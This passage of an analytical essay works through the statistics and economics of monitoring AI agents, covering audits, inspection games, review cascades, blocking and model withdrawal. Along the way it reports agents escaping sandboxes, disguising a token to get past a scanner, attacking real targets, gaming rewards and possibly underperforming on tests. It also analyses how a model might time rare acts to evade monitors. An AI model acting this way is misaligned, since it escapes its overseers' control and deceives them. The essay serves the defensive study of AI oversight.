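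In A, the company mainly needs a quick audit after release and a way to stop every copy if the audit finds a problem. A clean audit lowers the probability that the model is misaligned from 1% to about one in seven million, so further reading adds little. In B, a clean audit changes almost nothing, and bad sessions continue as long as the agents run, so the company needs continuous monitoring and a review cascade.

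A is also more dangerous if harm grows faster than the number of bad sessions, for example because copies build on one another's sabotage. If harm were proportional to the square of that number, A's expected harm over 100,000 sessions would be about 100 times B's.

The audit works so well in A only because the misaligned model reveals its misalignment at random, in one session out of five. A model that misbehaved only in certain situations could pass the audit. In April 2026, Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Redwood Research calls the probability of detecting such a model the assessment's reliability, and questions Anthropic's confidence in it. If the chance of misalignment is 1% before the assessment, finding no misalignment lowers it to about 0.01% when reliability is 99%, but only to 0.25% when reliability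 is 75%.

In four exercises, Anthropic audited models that it had deliberately made misaligned. The audits succeeded in the first three. In the fourth, they missed a model that put flaws into code only under a condition they never created, although the company's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour.

### What one confirmed case implies for the other copies

In A as described, a single confirmed case proves that the whole model is misaligned. In real deployments, one case is weaker evidence, because even a mostly fine model has some bad sessions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is misaligned and misbehaves in 20% of sessions, and otherwise it misbehaves in 0.2%. If reviewers read one random session and it is bad, the likelihood ratio is 100, and the probability that the model is misaligned rises from 1% to about 50%.

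But if that session is the only bad one among 50, the probability falls to about one in 50,000, since a misaligned model would have produced about ten bad sessions. The clean sessions matter as much as the bad one, but a user's complaint doesn't tell the company how many there were. In B, 100,000 sessions contain about 200 bad ones, so somebody would probably complain even if the model had no general problem.

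A confirmed case may also reveal a problem limited to one context. Suppose that 1% of sessions present a particular situation, and that the model misbehaves in 20% of those and never elsewhere. The average is again 0.2%, and a random audit of 50 sessions finds a case 9.5% of the time, as in B. Re-running the confirmed case can help show whether the context caused it. If the misbehaviour was pure chance, 50 re-runs from the same starting point have about a one-in-ten chance of producing it again. If the context caused it, they should produce it about ten times. The company can then search for similar sessions, where the rate is 100 times the average.

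Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents seem to have resulted much more from context than from chance. The internal research model kept attacking in most re-runs, and four of the seven known runs had the same target. This didn't require cooperation, since Anthropic reports that each incident involved a single instance that never tried to coordinate with other agents. The incidents are therefore strong evidence of how other copies would behave in the same kind of exercise, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave in ordinary coding.

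Anthropic describes misalignment as a spectrum, from a model that has misaligned goals in nearly every context to one that occasionally misbehaves in response to a single unusual prompt. The company considers misalignment more dangerous when it covers more contexts, because it is more likely to be present when a good opportunity to misbehave arises, but it is also easier to find before release. Mowshowitz doubts that a narrow trigger is much safer, since the trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or the chance to gain a lot. His logic seems right to me, because a rare trigger is reassuring only if it doesn't occur where misbehaviour would do the most damage.

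Misalignment could also spread between copies while they work, and Redwood Research expects this risk to grow as companies let agents keep more information from one session to the next. If each affected instance passes the problem on to *R* others on average, and *R* is below 1, one case leads to 1 ÷ (1 − *R*) cases in total, which is two if *R* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the number can keep growing. Anthropic responds that copies of Mythos Preview communicate mostly through text that monitors or employees read. If something unusual reached hundreds of instances over a few days, a person would probably come across it.

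Shared weights are a particular problem when the monitor runs on the same model as the agents. Anthropic points out that agents which rarely misbehave can supervise one another, but only if their failures are independent. In A, a monitor built on the misaligned model might fail in exactly the 1% of cases where the company needs it. Anthropic ran a few small tests of whether its models would overlook misbehaviour by another copy and saw nothing concerning, but says the scenarios were probably not very realistic. Its researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts, including some they chose without using a model's scores.

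### An agent that sets its own rate

An agent with a hidden goal might misbehave only very rarely. Anthropic argued in April 2026 that this would be hard to do well. Suppose a model meets *n* good opportunities and acts on each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it acts exactly once is

*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

The chance that the model acts exactly once is highest at *p* = 1/*n*, where it equals (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1). As *n* grows, that approaches 1/*e*, or about 37%. Even at that rate, the model has about a 63% chance of acting either never or at least twice. (The formula printed in Anthropic's footnote lacks a "1 −", but the percentages are correct.) Anthropic concludes that a model which attacked at all would probably attack several times, giving the monitors several chances to detect it.

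The 63% doesn't support the conclusion, because more than half of it is the chance that the model never acts. At the ideal rate, the model has a 37% chance of never acting, a 37% chance of acting once and a 26% chance of acting more than once. If it acts at all, the chance that it acts exactly once is 37 ÷ 63, or about 58%.

The table repeats the calculation for other rates when *n* is large. The last column assumes that each act independently has a 40% chance of reaching a reviewer who recognises it, the upper limit from the earlier rough estimate of total recall.

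| Average number of acts | Never | Exactly once | At least twice | Exactly once, if it acts at all | At least one act detected, if it acts at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 95% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 77% | 46% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 58% | 52% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 31% | 64% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3% | 96% | 3% | 87% |

A model has to average about 1.3 acts before it is more likely to act repeatedly than only once. The argument is therefore quite strong for harm that takes many acts, such as undermining a research programme over months, but weak for a single decisive act. Anthropic partly accepts this. It makes an exception for attacks that change the model's weights or prompts to discourage further attacks, and it claims significant protection only against threats from which it could recover.

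The 37% limit also assumes that the model's decisions are independent. If copies in similar situations all make the same choice, the model will tend to act either never or many times, which helps the monitors. But if later decisions depend on earlier ones, the chance of exactly one act can be much higher than 37%. More shared memory between sessions would make independence a less safe assumption.

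Some evidence suggests that current models are bad at controlling how often they act. Anthropic asked several to perform a harmless action at a specified low frequency. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 managed it only with obvious help, Mythos Preview did worse, and in more realistic settings none of the models took the action at all. Results on choosing good moments to act were mixed. Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt a hidden side task only when it was confident of going unnoticed. In one benchmark it attempted a single task and succeeded unnoticed about 35% of the time, well above its usual success rate, but in another the same instruction made its attempts less successful. Anthropic can't rule out that the models deliberately did badly on these tests.

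Reviewers may also detect a dangerous act without recognising the danger. Mowshowitz objects to a similar argument in Anthropic's August risk report, saying that a dangerous attempt might not look very different from the milder misbehaviour that companies already detect and tolerate. If reviewers classify the first attempt as overeagerness, the model's need to try several times is a much weaker safeguard.

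### Inspection games

If an agent responds to monitoring, its rate of misbehaviour depends partly on the monitoring. Game theorists study such situations as inspection games. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes an inspector who wants to deter another party from breaking the rules and, failing that, to detect violations as surely and early as possible. The theory applies to arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion.

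In the simplest version, a company decides whether to check a session, and at the same time the agent decides whether to violate its instructions. A check costs the company *c*. An unchecked violation does harm *H* to the company, and the agent gains *G*. A check stops any violation before it does harm, and an agent caught this way loses *F*.

| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Company checks** | Company −*c*, agent 0 | Company −*c*, agent −*F* |
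| **Company doesn't check** | Company 0, agent 0 | Company −*H*, agent +*G* |

As long as a check costs less than the harm it prevents, no fixed choice is stable. If the company never checks, the agent always violates, so the company should check. If the company always checks, the agent complies, so checking is a waste of money. In equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. Suppose the company checks with probability *x*. The agent is indifferent when its expected gain equals its expected loss, (1 − *x*) × *G* = *x* × *F*, so

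*x* = *G* ÷ (*G* + *F*).

If the agent violates with probability *y*, the company is indifferent when the cost of a check equals the harm it can expect to prevent, *c* = *y* × *H*, so

*y* = *c* ÷ *H*.

The rate of checking depends only on the agent's gains and losses. If the agent gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 9 when caught, the company checks 10% of sessions. Raising the agent's loss to 19 halves that rate but leaves the rate of violation unchanged. The rate of violation depends only on the company's costs. If a check costs 1 and an unchecked violation does harm of 1,000, the agent violates in one session in 1,000, and halving the cost of a check halves that rate.

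Real checks miss some violations. If a check catches a share *t* of them, the rate of checking becomes *G* ÷ (*t* × (*G* + *F*)) and the rate of violation *c* ÷ (*t* × *H*). At *t* = 50%, both rates in the example double, to 20% and one in 500. If *t* is below 10%, even checking every session won't deter the agent.

The company can do better by announcing its rate of checking and sticking to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that an inspector who can commit this way should choose the same rate as before, and that the other party then complies. With perfect checks, the company's average cost in the example falls from 1 to 0.1 per session. But the commitment has to be credible, and once the agent complies, checks find nothing and the company will be tempted to save money by stopping them.

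Von Stengel also analyses an inspector with a limited number of checks to spread over many periods. If the penalty for each caught violation is proportional to what it would have gained, the best inspection strategy doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so an inspector can follow it without knowing which ones it missed. If the inspector commits to its strategy in advance, the other party complies while checks remain and violates once they run out. A review team that visibly used up its weekly quota by Wednesday would not deter misbehaviour on Thursday.

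It's unclear how well this applies to AI agents. An overeager agent that bypasses a restriction to finish its task probably isn't weighing the risk of a check, so checking more often wouldn't deter it. Checks could deter a strategic model only if it knew roughly how often the company checks and cared about the consequences. Shared weights might make deterrence easier, because one confirmed violation could lead the company to withdraw every copy, which would be a large loss to a model with long-term goals. But if a single act could achieve most of what the model wanted, *G* would be far larger than *F*, and the company would have to check nearly everything.

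Checks must also come in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models situations with a critical time, the longest a violation can go undetected before the inspection regime has failed. If the critical time is a few seconds, offline review is too slow, however high its recall.

### Planning for the average or the worst case

Most misbehaviour that companies have reported doesn't look strategic. Agents usually worked around obstacles to finish a task and made little effort to hide it, so last month's rate is a reasonable guide to next month's. Anthropic likewise plans for average behaviour when it treats gaps in its monitoring coverage as a fixed reduction in recall. It argues that Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit the gaps, because the model didn't identify them when asked to guess and gets no feedback to learn from.

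Planning for the worst case also doesn't help a company choose between monitors, because every monitor is useless against an agent that can always evade detection.

However, a monitor can perform far worse in the worst case than on average. Anthropic's monitor detected 97% of side-task attempts in one benchmark, but almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy a METR tester devised. If a share *w* of real attempts used that strategy, recall would be about 97% × (1 − *w*), so the disagreement is largely about the size of *w*. For Mythos Preview, there is fairly good evidence that *w* is low. When models designed the attacks, with varying amounts of information about that strategy, the monitor caught 14 of 15 groups. But Anthropic acknowledges that its defences rely partly on secrecy, and that they would be weaker against a model whose training data someone had poisoned with instructions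 for evading them.

A low average rate of misbehaviour also does little to rule out surprises. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, citing increased uncertainty.

A company can choose differently for different kinds of act. If it can undo the damage, planning for the average seems sensible, because it can correct a wrong estimate as cases come in. If it can't, the first case may do serious harm before any correction, so the company should assume that the agent might choose its moment. The inspection game gives a rate of checking for such acts without an estimate of how common they are, but its formula requires *G* and *F*, and nobody knows how to measure what a model would gain from an act or lose by getting caught.

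## Costs, harms and what a flag should trigger

A monitor can be worth running even when nearly all its flags are wrong, as long as the rare correct ones prevent enough harm. The lowest rate of misbehaviour at which monitoring is still worthwhile depends on the monitor's error rates, the cost of running it, the cost of reviewing each flag and the harm prevented by each correct one.

### The break-even rate

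Suppose a company monitors every session at a cost of *m* each, and people review every flag at a cost of *C* each. Catching a bad session averts harm worth *B*. If a share *p* of sessions is bad, the average net benefit per session is

TPR × *p* × *B* − *m* − *C* × (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)).

The first term is the harm averted, and the last is the cost of reviewing both correct and false flags. Setting the whole expression to zero and solving for *p* gives the break-even prevalence:

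*p** = (*m* + FPR × *C*) ÷ (TPR × (*B* − *C*) + FPR × *C*).

The example monitor flags 90% of bad sessions and 1% of harmless ones. If it costs 5 cents per session and each review costs $10, a harmless session costs the company 15 cents on average, with 5 cents for monitoring and 10 cents for reviewing false flags.

| Harm averted by a catch | Break-even prevalence | Precision at that prevalence |
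|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 540 | 14% |
| $1,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1.5% |
| $100,000 | 1 in 600,000 | 0.015% |
| $10 million | 1 in 60 million | 0.00015% |

When *B* is much larger than *C*, misbehaviour that does 100 times as much harm can be 100 times as rare and still justify the monitoring. If one session in 600,000 is bad, reviewers read about 6,700 flagged sessions for each bad one they find. That costs about $67,000, and monitoring the sessions costs another $33,000, so the company spends $100,000 to avert $100,000 of harm. This monitor therefore pays for itself if the harm it could avert averages more than about 17 cents across all sessions.

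The $10 estimate for a review is probably too low. If a reviewer takes 48 minutes per transcript, as in the earlier estimate for a full-time reviewer, and costs $100 an hour, each review costs $80. The break-even rates then rise to about one in 1,000 for $1,000 of harm and one in 106,000 for $100,000 of harm. At that pace, reading all of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag each week would take 2,000 full-time reviewers.

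Adding a second automated stage greatly lowers the break-even rate. Suppose this stage costs $1 per flagged session and, like the first, passes on 90% of bad sessions and 1% of harmless ones, with errors independent of the first stage's. People then read very few harmless sessions, and even at $80 per review, the break-even rate for $100,000 of harm falls to about one in 1.2 million.

Severity can justify monitoring for very rare acts, but the argument is easy to abuse. Anyone who values a catch at $10 billion can justify watching for an act that occurs once in 60 billion sessions. The formula must also use the monitor's TPR for the specific act, which may be far lower than its average TPR. If the example monitor catches only 1% of the acts that do $100,000 of harm, the break-even rate rises from one in 600,000 to one in 6,700.

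### Benefits and costs outside the formula

The formula leaves out the possibility that monitoring may deter a strategic agent. It also leaves out what a company learns from each confirmed case, such as OpenAI's discovery that one of its prompts was encouraging evasion. If fixing the cause of one case prevents nine more like it, catching that case is worth ten times as much. The first few catches of any kind of misbehaviour are therefore the most valuable.

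The missing costs are harder to put a price on. If monitoring costs the people whose sessions it covers *v* per session in lost privacy, and each false flag does harm *W* to whoever it falls on, then

*p** = (*m* + *v* + FPR × (*C* + *W*)) ÷ (TPR × (*B* − *C*) + FPR × (*C* + *W*)).

If a false flag interrupts someone's work at a cost of $100, a review costs $10, and any loss of privacy is left out, the break-even rates rise to one in 780 for $1,000 of harm and one in 78,000 for $100,000. A more accurate monitor reduces the damage from false flags but not the loss of privacy, which also affects people whose sessions are never flagged.

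### Polygraph tests for spies

Harm to people wrongly flagged was central to a dispute about screening staff at the US Department of Energy's laboratories. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council committee calculated what would happen if 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, took a polygraph test. The committee assumed an accuracy index (the area under the ROC curve) of 0.90, which is higher than the research supports, and considered two thresholds for failing the test.

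| | Threshold that catches most spies | Threshold that limits false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Likelihood ratio of a fail | 5 | 51 |
| Share of fails who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The stricter test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The more sensitive test catches six more spies but also flags another 1,559 loyal employees, or about 260 for each extra spy. It is therefore better only if the benefit of catching a spy is more than 260 times the harm of wrongly flagging a loyal employee.

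A spy with access to nuclear secrets might well do that much damage, so these numbers alone don't rule out screening. But the committee called the choice between the two thresholds unacceptable. It also worried that spies with enough resources might learn to beat the test, that skilled people might leave or lose their jobs because of false positives, and that officials who trusted the test too much might relax other security measures.

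The committee also compared the polygraph with medical screening. Doctors can usually follow a positive screening result with a more accurate test, but no such test exists for the polygraph. The committee therefore recommended that agencies that use the polygraph at all treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation, and never as grounds for action against an employee.

The National Research Council committee thought that polygraph screening probably has some value in deterring people and getting them to confess. This value depends on people believing that the test works, however accurate it is. The committee called the evidence on accuracy "scanty and scientifically weak". All 57 studies that it used to measure accuracy involved specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, rather than real screening. Congress told the Department of Energy to revise its polygraph programme in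 light of the findings, but the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the screening to abolishing it.

AI monitoring has an advantage over the polygraph because reading the session is usually a good way to check a flag. A monitor may be very useful even when only 0.5% of its flags are correct, if a second stage can remove most of the false ones with little effort. Monitoring is more like the polygraph when the record doesn't settle the matter, for instance when reviewers have to decide whether an agent really believed it was in a simulation.

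### Scanning private messages

From 2021, a temporary exemption from EU privacy law allowed companies to scan private messages voluntarily for child sexual abuse. It expired on 3 April 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026). In July, members of the European Parliament voted 314 to 276 against reviving it, as former member Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0*. Rejection at that stage required 360 votes, so the revival went ahead. The revived rules apply until April 2028 and exclude end-to-end encrypted services, according to MLex's *Platforms set to regain EU legal basis for voluntary child abuse detection* (2026).

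Abuse material makes up a tiny share of what companies scan. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or one in 370,000, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025). At such a low rate, one might expect nearly all flags to be false. The official error figures are much better than that:

| Provider | 2023 | 2024 | What counts as an error |
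|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | An automatic flag that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | An action that the company later reversed |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | An automatic flag on which moderators took no action |

Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a figure. The other figures are shares of flags or actions, so they correspond to 1 minus precision, not to the false positive rate. Google's figures are for hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each file with those of known abuse images. If Google's 2024 error share applied to Microsoft's traffic, the false positive rate would be about one in 70 million. The Commission cites a rate of one in 50 billion for some tools.

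Hash matching is accurate because it looks for copies of material people have already identified. Yubo, a social app, also looks for new material and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. This requires software to interpret what it finds, which is much harder. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise 9.6 million false flags on traffic the size of Microsoft's. The digital rights group EDRi (2023) warns that errors in grooming detection in particular could wrongly implicate a large part of the EU's population.

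Monitoring AI agents involves both kinds of task. A rule that looks for a specific forbidden command resembles hash matching and could work well even if violations are extremely rare. Deciding whether an agent is deceiving its user is more like detecting grooming.

The official figures are also less reassuring than they look. Meta's figure leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed, and a flag that a company confirms may still be of no use to the police. Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports in 2024 from NCMEC, the US clearing house for company reports, but only 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a joint government and police publication. heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that the police passed cases on to state authorities about 16,000 times.

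The scanners weren't necessarily wrong about the other 48%. The reports come from many companies and include public posts, and something can break a platform's rules without being a crime in Germany. But the figure shows how much precision depends on who decides what counts as a correct flag. An AI company could get a similarly flattering figure by counting a flag as correct whenever its monitor accurately described the agent's action, even if reviewers thought most of those actions harmless.

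The benefits are uncertain too. The European Commission points to thousands of identified children and millions of images removed from circulation. But Germany's count of 19,344 children in 2024 includes cases that may have nothing to do with the internet. Austria, which counted only children identified through NCMEC reports, found six that year from about 18,000 reports. Removing images also spares victims further distress, but such different counts leave *B* very uncertain.

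Critics consider this a reason to stop the scanning. Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, objects that the Commission cannot link the scanning to convictions and that it admits its data are insufficient to judge proportionality. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reports that the German police were still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month after the exemption expired. That suggests many reports don't depend on the exemption. But the average in 2024 was about 17,000 a month, so the number may still have fallen substantially.

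Supporters reply that the harm is too serious to wait for better data. B.T. reports that several children's organisations called the withdrawal of the scheme "irresponsible". In Il Sole 24 Ore, the EU's home affairs commissioner, Magnus Brunner, describes its return as an essential step towards protecting children. The Commission sees no indication that the exemption is disproportionate and rejects any numerical standard based on how many children it rescues.

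False flags are rare for known images, so the disagreement there is mainly about privacy and how much the scanning achieves, and better detection wouldn't resolve it. Parliament's compromise was to limit what companies may scan, much as an AI company might monitor only agents with access to sensitive systems.

### What reversibility changes

Once a monitor has flagged something, a company can respond in several ways, and they differ greatly in what a mistake costs.

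| Response | What it can still prevent | Cost if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Nothing directly, but it helps people trace and repair damage | Storage and some loss of privacy |
| Later review | Repeat acts and damage that people can still undo | A reviewer's time |
| Pausing the session | The agent's next actions | A delay, or the unfinished work if nobody can resume it |
| Live blocking | The flagged action itself | An interrupted task |
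| Withdrawing the model | Everything that the model would have done | All of its useful work |

Whether to interrupt an agent depends on how much of the harm someone could undo later. Let *I* be the harm that only an immediate interruption would prevent, and *D* the cost of interrupting harmless work. If the flag is correct with probability *P*, interrupting is worthwhile when *P* × *I* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *D*, or

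*P* > *D* ÷ (*D* + *I*).

Suppose that a mistaken interruption costs $20. If an agent is about to delete a file that would cost $5 to restore from a backup, the company should stop it only if the flag is at least 80% likely to be correct. If the agent is about to send customer data to an outside address, doing $100,000 of permanent damage, a 0.02% chance that the flag is correct is enough. If one session in 10,000 is bad, about 0.9% of the example monitor's flags are correct, so a typical flag would justify stopping the data transfer but not the file deletion.

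Reversibility also affects whether monitoring is worthwhile, because *B* counts only the harm that a catch averts. Suppose an act does $100,000 of harm, 99% of it immediately. Offline review can avert at most $1,000, so at $10 per review its break-even rate is one in 6,000. Live blocking could avert the whole $100,000, so its break-even rate is one in 78,000, even if each false block costs $100.

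Delay can make a reversible act irreversible. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, a reviewer who finds a deletion within a week can have the files restored, but one who finds it after two months can't.

### Blocking an action before it runs

Live blocking suits cybersecurity tests because a false block wastes one test run, while a model that gets out can damage another organisation's systems. The classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2026 responds when a model tries to escape, aggressively probes a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside testers of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor their runs continuously and end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

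Ending the task matters because agents often look for another way round an obstacle. If a monitor has a 90% chance of blocking each attempt, independently of the others, an agent that keeps trying has a 65% chance of getting through within ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10). If the first block ends the task, the agent's chance is 10%. A persistent agent may do better than 65%, because each block gives it information about what the monitor catches.

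A long-running internal OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox to post results on GitHub also tried, in another task, to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked its command because it contained an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran. It wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. The scanner did not detect a violation in any single step of this workaround, so OpenAI built a monitor that evaluates the whole sequence of actions.

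Blocking has a further risk in training, because a model that earns rewards by getting past a monitor may learn to evade it. Anthropic built a modified version of its classifier for training environments to avoid this incentive. Developers can also undo a problem in training unusually completely, by going back to an earlier copy of the model. Anthropic did this in February after signs that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, discarding three days of training and changing the environments.

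### Stopping a conversation after a flag

OpenAI's misalignment monitoring for API customers is less suited to single irreversible acts. Because it runs alongside the agent, it can prevent later actions but can't undo completed ones. OpenAI therefore tells customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

The system's options also depend on how a customer connects to the model. It can stop a conversation only if it can recognise the next request as part of the same conversation. For some other requests, it can send an alert but can't stop the agent, and it doesn't cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface. An alert that marks a request as paused confirms only that OpenAI registered the block, so the agent may still be running.

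Because a flag isn't proof of misbehaviour, the customer has to investigate. OpenAI advises customers to stop sending further actions, not to retry automatically, to keep their records, and to have someone compare what the agent did with what they wanted. This makes sense because the customer knows the task best, but it also means the customer has to spend time reviewing false flags. The alert includes at most a category of concern, without a transcript. For customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, it may not include any reason, so stronger privacy can make a flag harder to check.

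There is no general way to resume a conversation that the system has stopped, so a false flag late in a long task could waste hours of work. The system should therefore require stronger evidence before it stops one. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running internal model instead pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. A false flag then does much less harm, which justifies pausing on weaker evidence, as long as the user checks properly before resuming. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

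### Withdrawing a model

OpenAI had paused all internal use of that model while it built the new safeguards. Withdrawing a model makes sense when the harm that gets past the safeguards outweighs the model's useful work. If a session is worth *V* on average, a bad session does harm *H*, and the safeguards prevent a share *t* of that harm, the company should withdraw the model when

*p* × (1 − *t*) × *H* > *V*.

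Suppose a session is worth $5 and a bad one does $100,000 of harm. If the safeguards prevent half the harm, the company should withdraw the model once more than one session in 10,000 is bad. If they prevent 90%, the limit is one in 2,000. Better safeguards can therefore justify bringing a model back even if it misbehaves as often as before.

OpenAI tested its safeguards by replaying a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low-severity. The company gives no detection rate, and the model didn't necessarily repeat the same behaviour in each replay. The severity ratings are also open to question, because one of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, and it did no damage only because it timed out. The value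 of monitoring depends on the harm such a command would usually do, not on what happened the one time it failed.

The GitHub post shows how quickly an action can become irreversible. OpenAI soon closed the model's submission, which described a faster way to train a small language model, but other participants in the public contest had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The disclosure did little harm, but if the submission had included a password or dangerous code, closing it couldn't have contained the leak either.

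Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for withdrawing the model and describing the problem candidly, but objects to its bringing back a model still inclined to get round its restrictions. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and says this helped keep it aligned. Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the main problem. The objection to bringing the model back is strongest if future models get better at avoiding detection. In the example, if the share of harm that the safeguards prevent fell from 90% to 50%, five times as much harm would get through even if the model misbehaved no more often.

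## One deployment at four rates of misbehaviour

Suppose a company runs one million agent sessions a day and monitors all of them. Its monitor flags 90% of bad sessions and 1% of harmless ones, and a reviewer can read 100 flagged sessions a day. This example is hypothetical, but most of its numbers are fairly realistic. OpenAI's monitor checked very roughly 130,000 to 600,000 sessions a day, based on a five-month total reported by SecurityBrief New Zealand. *hacktrace* (2026) tested detectors of reward hacking, in which a model passes a coding task by a shortcut instead of solving it. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detectors caught 68% to 98% of the shortcuts. One that caught 92% overall caught only 71% on tasks where the model could edit the tests, so a monitor that catches 90% of bad sessions overall won't catch 90% of every kind of misbehaviour.

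The least realistic number is probably the 100 reviews a day, which leaves under five minutes for each. If each session took 48 minutes to review, as estimated earlier for a full-time reviewer, the company would need ten times as many reviewers as the table shows.

| Bad sessions | Flags a day | Correct flags | Bad sessions missed | Reviewers needed | Reviews per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
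| 1 in 5 | 188,000 | 180,000 | 20,000 | 1,880 | 1.04 |
| 1 in 100 | 18,900 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 189 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,089 | 90 | 10 | 101 | 112 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 100 | 11,112 |

With *N* sessions a day, of which a share *p* is bad,

flags = FPR × *N* + (TPR − FPR) × *p* × *N*.

The first term is 10,000 flags a day however well the agents behave. When the rate of misbehaviour falls by a factor of 100, from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the workload falls by less than 1%. The company still needs about 100 reviewers, but they read about 100 times as much for each bad session they find.

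### One in five

At this rate, one reviewer can find the problem in a morning. About six of 30 randomly chosen sessions will be bad, and the chance that none are is about one in 800. If exactly six are bad, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 8% to 39%. That estimate is rough, but if the misbehaviour is serious, any rate in that range is enough reason to repair the model or withdraw it.

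Reading every flag would take 1,880 people and mostly confirm what the company already knows. Automatically stopping every flagged session is a better stopgap, though it would interrupt 8,000 harmless sessions a day. It would also leave 20,000 bad sessions among the 812,000 that the monitor didn't flag, or one in 41, which is still worse than the one-in-100 case.

The right fix depends on the cause. If the misbehaviour comes from one kind of task, the company can stop assigning that kind of task. ai.rud.is reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using several models and deliberately giving them internet access. In ten of the runs (8%), an agent acted against real targets. Few ordinary tasks would have a rate close to that.

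If the cause is in training, the company has to fix the training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This is good evidence that flawed environments can cause severe misbehaviour, but it doesn't show how much a particular fix would reduce it.

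Companies do sometimes stop work on this scale. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards (Mills, 2026, *Scoop: Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Axios). But a high rate alone doesn't justify withdrawing the agents. If the misbehaviour is mild overselling, fixing it in the next version is probably enough, since the agents' work can easily be worth more than the harm.

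### One in 100

Here about half of the monitor's flags are correct, so people can read them directly. The company doesn't need all 189 reviewers to learn what is going wrong. Ten reviewers who read 1,000 randomly chosen flags a day will find about 476 bad sessions. If they read 1,000 random sessions instead, they will find about ten.

With a second automated stage as good as the first and with independent errors, reading everything would take 82 reviewers instead of 189, but the stage would also discard 900 bad sessions a day. The extra stage may be worthwhile if someone has to act on every case, for example to repair damage. It adds little if the company mainly wants examples to help it find causes and improve training.

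Retraining on the catches is risky because it may remove only the kinds of misbehaviour the monitor recognises. Suppose that it eliminates 90% of the misbehaviour the monitor catches and none of what it misses. Correct flags fall from 9,000 to 900 a day, but this overstates the improvement, because bad sessions fall only from 10,000 to 1,900. The monitor's TPR also drops to 47%. Reviewers should therefore keep reading some random unflagged sessions, and the company should prefer repairs that remove a cause, such as a broken training task.

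The number of incidents is a poor guide to whether a company is in this situation. Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September, many of them from tests. The example deployment would produce 10,000 bad sessions in a day if one session in 100 were bad, but would take 27 years to produce that many if the rate were one in a million.

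### One in 10,000

At a misbehaviour rate of one in 10,000, 101 reviewers would read all the flags, which would include 90 bad sessions a day, fewer than one per reviewer. The reviewers would probably miss some of these because real cases would be so rare. The company should add a second stage and have people read the most suspicious sessions first.

If the second stage is as good as the first and its errors are independent, it leaves 81 bad sessions and 100 harmless ones, which two reviewers can read. If the stages share errors as in the earlier cascade example, the second stage leaves about 1,080 harmless sessions, and the company needs 12 reviewers. Ranking the sessions helps in either case. If a stricter threshold catches 40% of bad sessions and flags 0.01% of harmless ones, the first 140 sessions in the queue include 40 bad ones.

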